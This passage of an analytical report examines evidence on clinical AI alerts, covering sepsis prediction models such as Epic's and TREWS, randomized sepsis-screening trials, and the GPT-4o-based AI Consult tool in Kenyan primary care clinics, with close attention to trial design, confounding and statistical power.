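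This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right, and two of the four systems did better. The old version, running silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its accuracy, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers removed scores that came after clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

Most of the alerts were still wrong. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alarms per patient, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

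The table counts each visit once, but the software recalculates scores every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set off many alerts. Staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would cut the number sharply, but the rest would be no more accurate.

The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, and these made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Its definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so it did not count patients whose infection nobody recognised as missed cases. Staff also received the alerts, so an alert could prompt them to order the cultures and antibiotics that later made it appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis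 after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

### Why clinicians answered TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). At the request of clinicians, it issued an alert only after the patient showed a sign of organ damage, rather than as early as possible, so that a doctor who came to the bedside would have something to find. The doctor then confirmed that the patient had sepsis, dismissed the alert, or paused it until she knew more.

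*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two years in five hospitals. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, usually within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The paper also reports that users of most other systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital employs dedicated staff.

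The 38% is higher than the share of correct alerts at any of the four Epic hospitals, but the clinicians themselves decided which alerts were correct. A doctor who trusts the system may confirm alerts too readily, and one who wrongly dismisses an alert makes it look like a false alarm.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the previous alert had done. To explain the score, the screen listed the patient's measurements and starred those that had affected it most, but clinicians had little time to explore this list. They did not think understanding the logic of a particular alert would change their decision.

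They trusted the system instead because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, a colleague or head of department had recommended it, and they could put questions to the developers. Some wanted to see the validation studies. One doctor would check whether the study population "looks like the patients that I'm treating". This kind of knowledge is closer to what a pilot learns about TCAS in training than to MYCIN's answers to WHY.

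Such trust can be misplaced, since a department head can recommend a poor system in good faith, and hundreds of hospitals bought the first Epic model. Doctors using TREWS could guard against this by examining the patient. Waiting for visible signs made the alerts easier to check but lost some of the time that an early warning is supposed to gain.

The interviewees had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to take part, so they probably include few of its opponents. The researchers also had an interest in the result. Scientific American reports that Suchi Saria, who led the work, had founded Bayesian Health, the company that developed the system.

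### Fewer deaths after a prompt response

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result for TREWS. The study included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

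All these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or missing ones and has no comparison group without TREWS. Response times were also not randomized. Doctors confirm sepsis sooner when the case is clear, and patients with clear cases may do better for other reasons.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients have textbook sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 1,000 have a confusing mixture of illnesses, of whom 20% die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the textbook cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and the speed of the response to the alert makes no difference to survival. Among the 1,200 patients with a prompt confirmation, 160 die, or 13.3%. Among the other 800, 140 die, or 17.5%. The 4.2-point difference comes entirely from the mix of patients in each group.

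Statistical adjustment removes this error only if the record shows which patients' cases were confusing. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because doctors hurry to the sickest patients. In that case, the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points. Faster treatment plausibly helped some of these patients, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) overstates the evidence by calling the research a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

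### Randomized trials

A large randomized trial has since found fewer deaths with a much simpler alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes the SCREEN trial, which ran in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used the qSOFA score and went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. At first the alert ran silently in every ward. Every two months, staff in five more wards, chosen at random, began to see the alerts.

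*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports a trial of 60,055 patients in which the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. Patients with visible alerts were also about twice as likely to have an order for intravenous fluid within 12 hours of the alert, and 30% more likely to have a lactate test in that time.

This trial is far better evidence than the TREWS comparison, because the date each ward got the alerts was set at random. However, more of the patients with visible alerts came late in the trial, and the COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of it. The researchers adjusted for time, but the groups may still have differed, since 17.6% of patients met the alert criteria in the silent periods and 14.6% did when alerts were visible. According to NEJM Journal Watch, staff also received training, and the hospitals expected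 them to acknowledge and document each alert. Part of the benefit may come from that discipline, as it did with the forms in Leeds.

Other trials found better care more reliably than better survival. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a computer paged doctors when a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss part of the recommended treatment. With the pages, 22.7% of patients received all the recommended care, compared with 17.1% without them. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without. Each group had fewer than 60 deaths, so the true difference could be almost three percentage points in either direction, and the trial does not establish whether the pages saved lives.

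*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two more sepsis alerts. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In an emergency department where the warning also went to a pharmacist, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and over 28 days patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The pharmacist may well have mattered as much as the warning, since the system did not depend on one busy doctor noticing the warning.

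A more recent approach is to assess the care afterwards. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial of 301 patients in which software using an LLM read the records and sent doctors feedback on whether they had met an official standard for sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without, but intensive-care admissions and deaths did not differ significantly. Most of the gain came from one item, giving a large dose of fluid, and whether doctors meet that requirement depends heavily on how they document it. Better record-keeping could therefore explain much of the improvement.

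### Choosing doses with and without an explanation

Once doctors have recognised sepsis, they must decide how much fluid to give and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. There is often no agreed right dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose both doses for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with an explanation of which facts about the patient had most influenced it.

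The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses the doctors chose. Adding an explanation did not make the suggestions more influential. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to have been influenced by them. Neither experience nor attitude to AI predicted how far a doctor followed the advice.

The experiment measured influence on the doctors' doses, so it cannot show whether those doses got better or worse. It casts doubt on research that asks doctors what they want from an explanation, including the Stanford survey in which they rated explanations above everything else. Clinicians at the TREWS hospital said that an alert's logic would not change their decisions. This fits Nagendran and colleagues' result, but it is also only the clinicians' own account. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior doctor preferred one style of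 explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". An explanation that doctors like because it matches their own view may be of little use when that view is wrong.

A later experiment in a simulated intensive-care ward recorded each doctor's doses before and after the AI's advice. According to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors with identical information chose widely different first doses and changed them in 105 of 228 cases after seeing the advice. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe, and doctors whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept those. An unusual first dose was therefore not a useful sign of who needed protection from unsafe advice.

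### Ignored alerts and the usual size of the effect

Ignoring alerts is partly a reasonable response when few of them are right. On the invented ward where 4% of alerts are right, a nurse must check about 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. At five minutes each, the checks take more than two hours, while other patients wait. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff in one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

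A doctor who doesn't acknowledge an alert may have seen it and acted without clicking, or may never have opened it. The low response rates therefore don't measure how often doctors considered the advice and rejected it. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeated alerts, sending alerts to a special team, or grading them by urgency, as the Kenyan program AI Consult does with coloured alerts.

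Even when clinicians respond, the average benefit is modest. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials from many fields of medicine, with 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The gain varied widely between trials, and in the most successful quarter it was between 10 and 62 points.

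Patients' health improved much less, by a median of 0.3 points across the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target for blood pressure. An earlier review of 55 trials in chronic disease, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, similarly found that care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, but patients' results improved in only 11 of the 36 that measured them.

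The gap is about as large as expected if each extra treatment helps only some of the people who get it. If the recommended care brings one more patient in 20 to the target, then treating 5.8 more patients in every 100 brings 0.3 more to the target. A small average effect can still be worthwhile when the software is cheap and the disease is as deadly as sepsis, but a trial needs tens of thousands of patients to detect it. Kwan and colleagues found larger gains where fewer patients had already been receiving the recommended care, since an alert can't improve treatment for a patient whose doctor was already providing that care.

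## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: from an early study to a randomized trial

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed its records found treatment errors in about half of the visits, so alerts had plenty of room to improve care. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and one of supervised practice. One officer says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. Penda's program AI Consult uses an LLM to check these officers' notes while the patient is still in the room.

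### How the program checks a visit

The officer types the patient's complaint, her findings, the tests she wants, a diagnosis and the drugs into an electronic record. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the program sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o each time she leaves one of these fields. It adds a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of what should get each colour. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in about three seconds.

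A green tick means no concern. A yellow alert appears as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but doesn't require a change to the entry. Michigan Public describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. She received a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

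Like AIDA in the blood banks, AI Consult lets the user decide first and then flags particular entries as possible errors. Because it uses an LLM, it can comment on almost any illness, whereas AIDA could check only one kind of analysis. However, AI Consult's warnings are less reliable than AIDA's.

Penda needed many attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained her plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. Penda tried the same for gaps in the patient's history, then relaxed the rule because officers got too many alerts. It added the green tick after noticing that officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

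In the 2024 version, officers had to click a button to get comments, and did so in only about 60% of visits. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from that version. The LLM had made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the officer's final notes. Officers made changes in only 38% of all records, so they seem to have adopted harmful advice more readily than advice in general.

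The guidance agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 records. At least 101 of the 115 records with harmful advice therefore agreed with the guidelines, which suggests that such agreement is weak evidence that advice is safe for a particular patient. Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of that size would contain no harmful advice. The program may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers more likely applied different standards.

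### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Korom and colleagues tested the automatic version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the program recorded alerts but did not show them.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes without knowing about AI Consult and scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

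| | Visits with an error, no program | Visits with an error, with program | Relative reduction, March–April | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The headline reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors come from March and April. In the first month, both reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

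During that month, officers with the program left at least one red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see the alerts. Many alerts arrived too slowly to be useful, and officers didn't read or act on many others. Penda made the program faster and chose a respected user in each clinic to coach colleagues. It also sent each officer her rate of unresolved alerts and her rank among her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. Penda sped up the program and introduced the coaching so close together that their effects cannot be separated.

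An officer can clear a red alert by changing the treatment, or sometimes just by adding a sentence to the notes. The physicians' ratings have the same weakness, because the physicians also had only the notes to go on. By the end of the study, a typical note had 600 characters with the program and 490 without. If an officer asks about a symptom but doesn't write down the answer, the rater sees an error, even though the consultation may have been good. Better record-keeping could explain much of the improvement in history-taking. It could explain less of the improvement in treatment, because the record lists the drugs either way, and the physicians found fewer inappropriate drugs with the program. But the treatment score also covered written advice and follow-up plans.

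Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have produced the benefit.

For treatment, the alert colours partly matched the physicians' judgement. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green tick is weak reassurance. For tests, the colour was unrelated to the physicians' ratings.

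Officers also seemed to learn from the program. Among its users, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red dropped from 45% to 35%, but it did not drop in the silent group. The users may have become better clinicians, or better at writing notes that GPT-4o would not mark red. Nobody tested how they performed once the program was taken away.

All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The other worked for Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit the bias these interests could cause, but they do not prevent the choice of a measure that favours longer notes.

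When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the program were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered. Visits with the program took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It reports a cluster-randomized trial of the automatic version with 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics, of whom 52 had the program and 51 did not. The trial compared the two groups over the same months, unlike the before-and-after study of the Leeds system in eight hospitals.

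This team was more independent of the companies, though not completely. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Korom and Kiptinness, who had led the earlier study, were among the authors and hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the program, but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

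Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the program. A treatment failure meant the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know who had used the program, decided which reported events counted. The analysis covers 9,347 patients.

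| | With program | Without program | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

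Treatment failure was rare, so the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is close to a ratio of risks and means about 23% fewer failures. Before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with the program (102 compared with 94). Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that the decrease appears only after statistical adjustment.

The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the officer. Officers in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the program group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this imbalance can reverse a result.

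| | Failures with program | Failures without program |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The program does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic with the sicker population. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still imprecise because the trial averaged fewer than two treatment failures per officer.

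### No effect shown, or no effect?

The confidence interval for treatment failure runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The result is compatible with the program preventing a large share of failures or none.

The trial did not show that the program reduced treatment failure. The abstract's claim that it "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days" is stronger than the evidence supports. According to the abstract, any benefit is probably modest. That is true in absolute terms because failures are so rare, but the lower end of the interval would still mean preventing about half of them.

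Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from a tool that only displays comments, since few medical interventions halve the rate of an outcome. The width of the published interval implies that a trial of this size would detect a true 23% reduction only about one time in three.

The estimates favoured the program in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all clinics. If that average favours the program, most of the clinic estimates will too.

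Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. The trial also started four days after the earlier study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the program that spring. Anything they learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

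### Better notes without visible changes in care

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the program, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. For example, if 50% of treatment plans earned at least a given rating without the program, 63% would earn it with the program. The physicians did not know which notes came from officers with the program, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

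Agweyu and colleagues take these ratings as strong evidence of better care. But the program let officers copy parts of GPT-4o's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been rating the model's writing. A written treatment plan can also look better even if the patient gets the same drug.

The trial's measures of what officers did are less encouraging. Officers with the program were no better at using antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure, and no more likely to start treatment for it. The program also didn't clearly improve malaria prescriptions or the detection of malnutrition in young children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so the trial could have missed useful improvements. The only significant difference was that officers with the program classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). Agweyu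 and colleagues suggest this is because the program had identified some patients as already diabetic, but with this many comparisons, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

AI Consult improved the written plan but perhaps had much less effect on the treatment patients received before they left the clinic. This may partly explain why outcomes did not change even though decisions were rated better.

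### How many failures better decisions could prevent

Even a real improvement in treatment would be hard to detect in patient outcomes. In the earlier study, physicians found a treatment error in 57% of visits without the program, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most patients evidently recover despite the errors. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's account that many illnesses in primary care get better with little treatment. A cold, for example, goes away even if a clinician mistakenly prescribes an antibiotic.

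These figures give a rough upper limit on the benefit. Suppose every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the program prevents dangerous errors as often as harmless ones. If it prevents 13% of errors, it also prevents 13% of failures, which would lower the rate from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 17 and 18. This trial's precision suggests that a new trial would need about 120,000 patients, and proportionally more officers, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If only half of the failures resulted from errors, it would need nearly half a million patients.

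The assumption about dangerous errors may be too pessimistic, since red alerts are meant for the most serious problems. But the maximum of 13% is well below the trial's adjusted estimate of 23%, so that estimate may be partly due to chance.

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more and are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in them would take a similar number of patients, more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, a senior author who works for PATH, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. The team decided against extending the trial because of cost and practical difficulties.

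Fourteen days is also too short to see some of the benefits. If Njeri had sent the four-month-old boy home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and his parents might have told the research assistant that he was well. The trial would then have counted the visit as a success despite the missed heart defect. Treating high blood pressure also prevents strokes that would have occurred years later.

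Patients may react badly to better care. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients are more satisfied when they get the medicine they expected. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may therefore return with the same cough, which is recorded as a treatment failure in the trial if it counts as an unresolved symptom.

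### What officers did with red alerts

The family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the LLM's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were outright refusals, so in at least 484 the officer followed the advice in part or in full. Because nearly all the advice was good, the usual mistake was probably to follow only part of it. For example, an officer might order the suggested test but keep the unsuitable drug.

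These figures are the trial's nearest equivalent to uptake, because the officer had made an entry before the program flagged it. They show that correct advice often had less effect than it could have had. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so it was a fair test of ordinary use, but it can't show what the program would achieve if officers acted on all the good advice. The 42 poor recommendations are too few to show much about how officers resist wrong advice. The sample also includes only red alerts, so it leaves out the cases in which the program missed an error and displayed a green tick.

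### Safety and cost

Twenty-seven hospital admissions and six deaths occurred during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the program. Agweyu and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the program "was safe", but the interval for admissions and deaths runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. They acknowledge later in the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

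The safety reports from the earlier study show why it matters whether staff see alerts, as well as whether the alerts are right. Staff filed 12 reports, two of which concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who was not shown the program's alerts. The program had been running silently and had recorded several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen died in the first month of the study, when officers could not reliably see red alerts. The program had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the advice. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the program's advice had caused harm, but staff could report only the problems they noticed.

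GPT-4o cost four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the program (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). Officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often with the program as without it, so they may have chosen cheaper ones. Agweyu and colleagues looked at spending only after the trial, and their comparison leaves out the cost of building the program and supporting its users.

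GPT-4o's fees come to $8 for each failure prevented if the program prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, and $40 if it prevents only one. These fees are so low that officers' time matters more in deciding whether to use the program. The extra 3.4 minutes per visit in the earlier study would add up to 57 hours per 1,000 patients, which an overcrowded clinic could hardly spare. In the trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the program doesn't have to slow officers down that much.

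Mateen says he is working to introduce the program in other countries. Agweyu and colleagues expect it might help more in clinics with lower standards than Penda's, because there are more errors to correct there. But many of those clinics would lack Penda's electronic records, regular audits and coaching. In the first month of the earlier study, before Penda had fixed the program and coached its staff, officers who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than those who could not.
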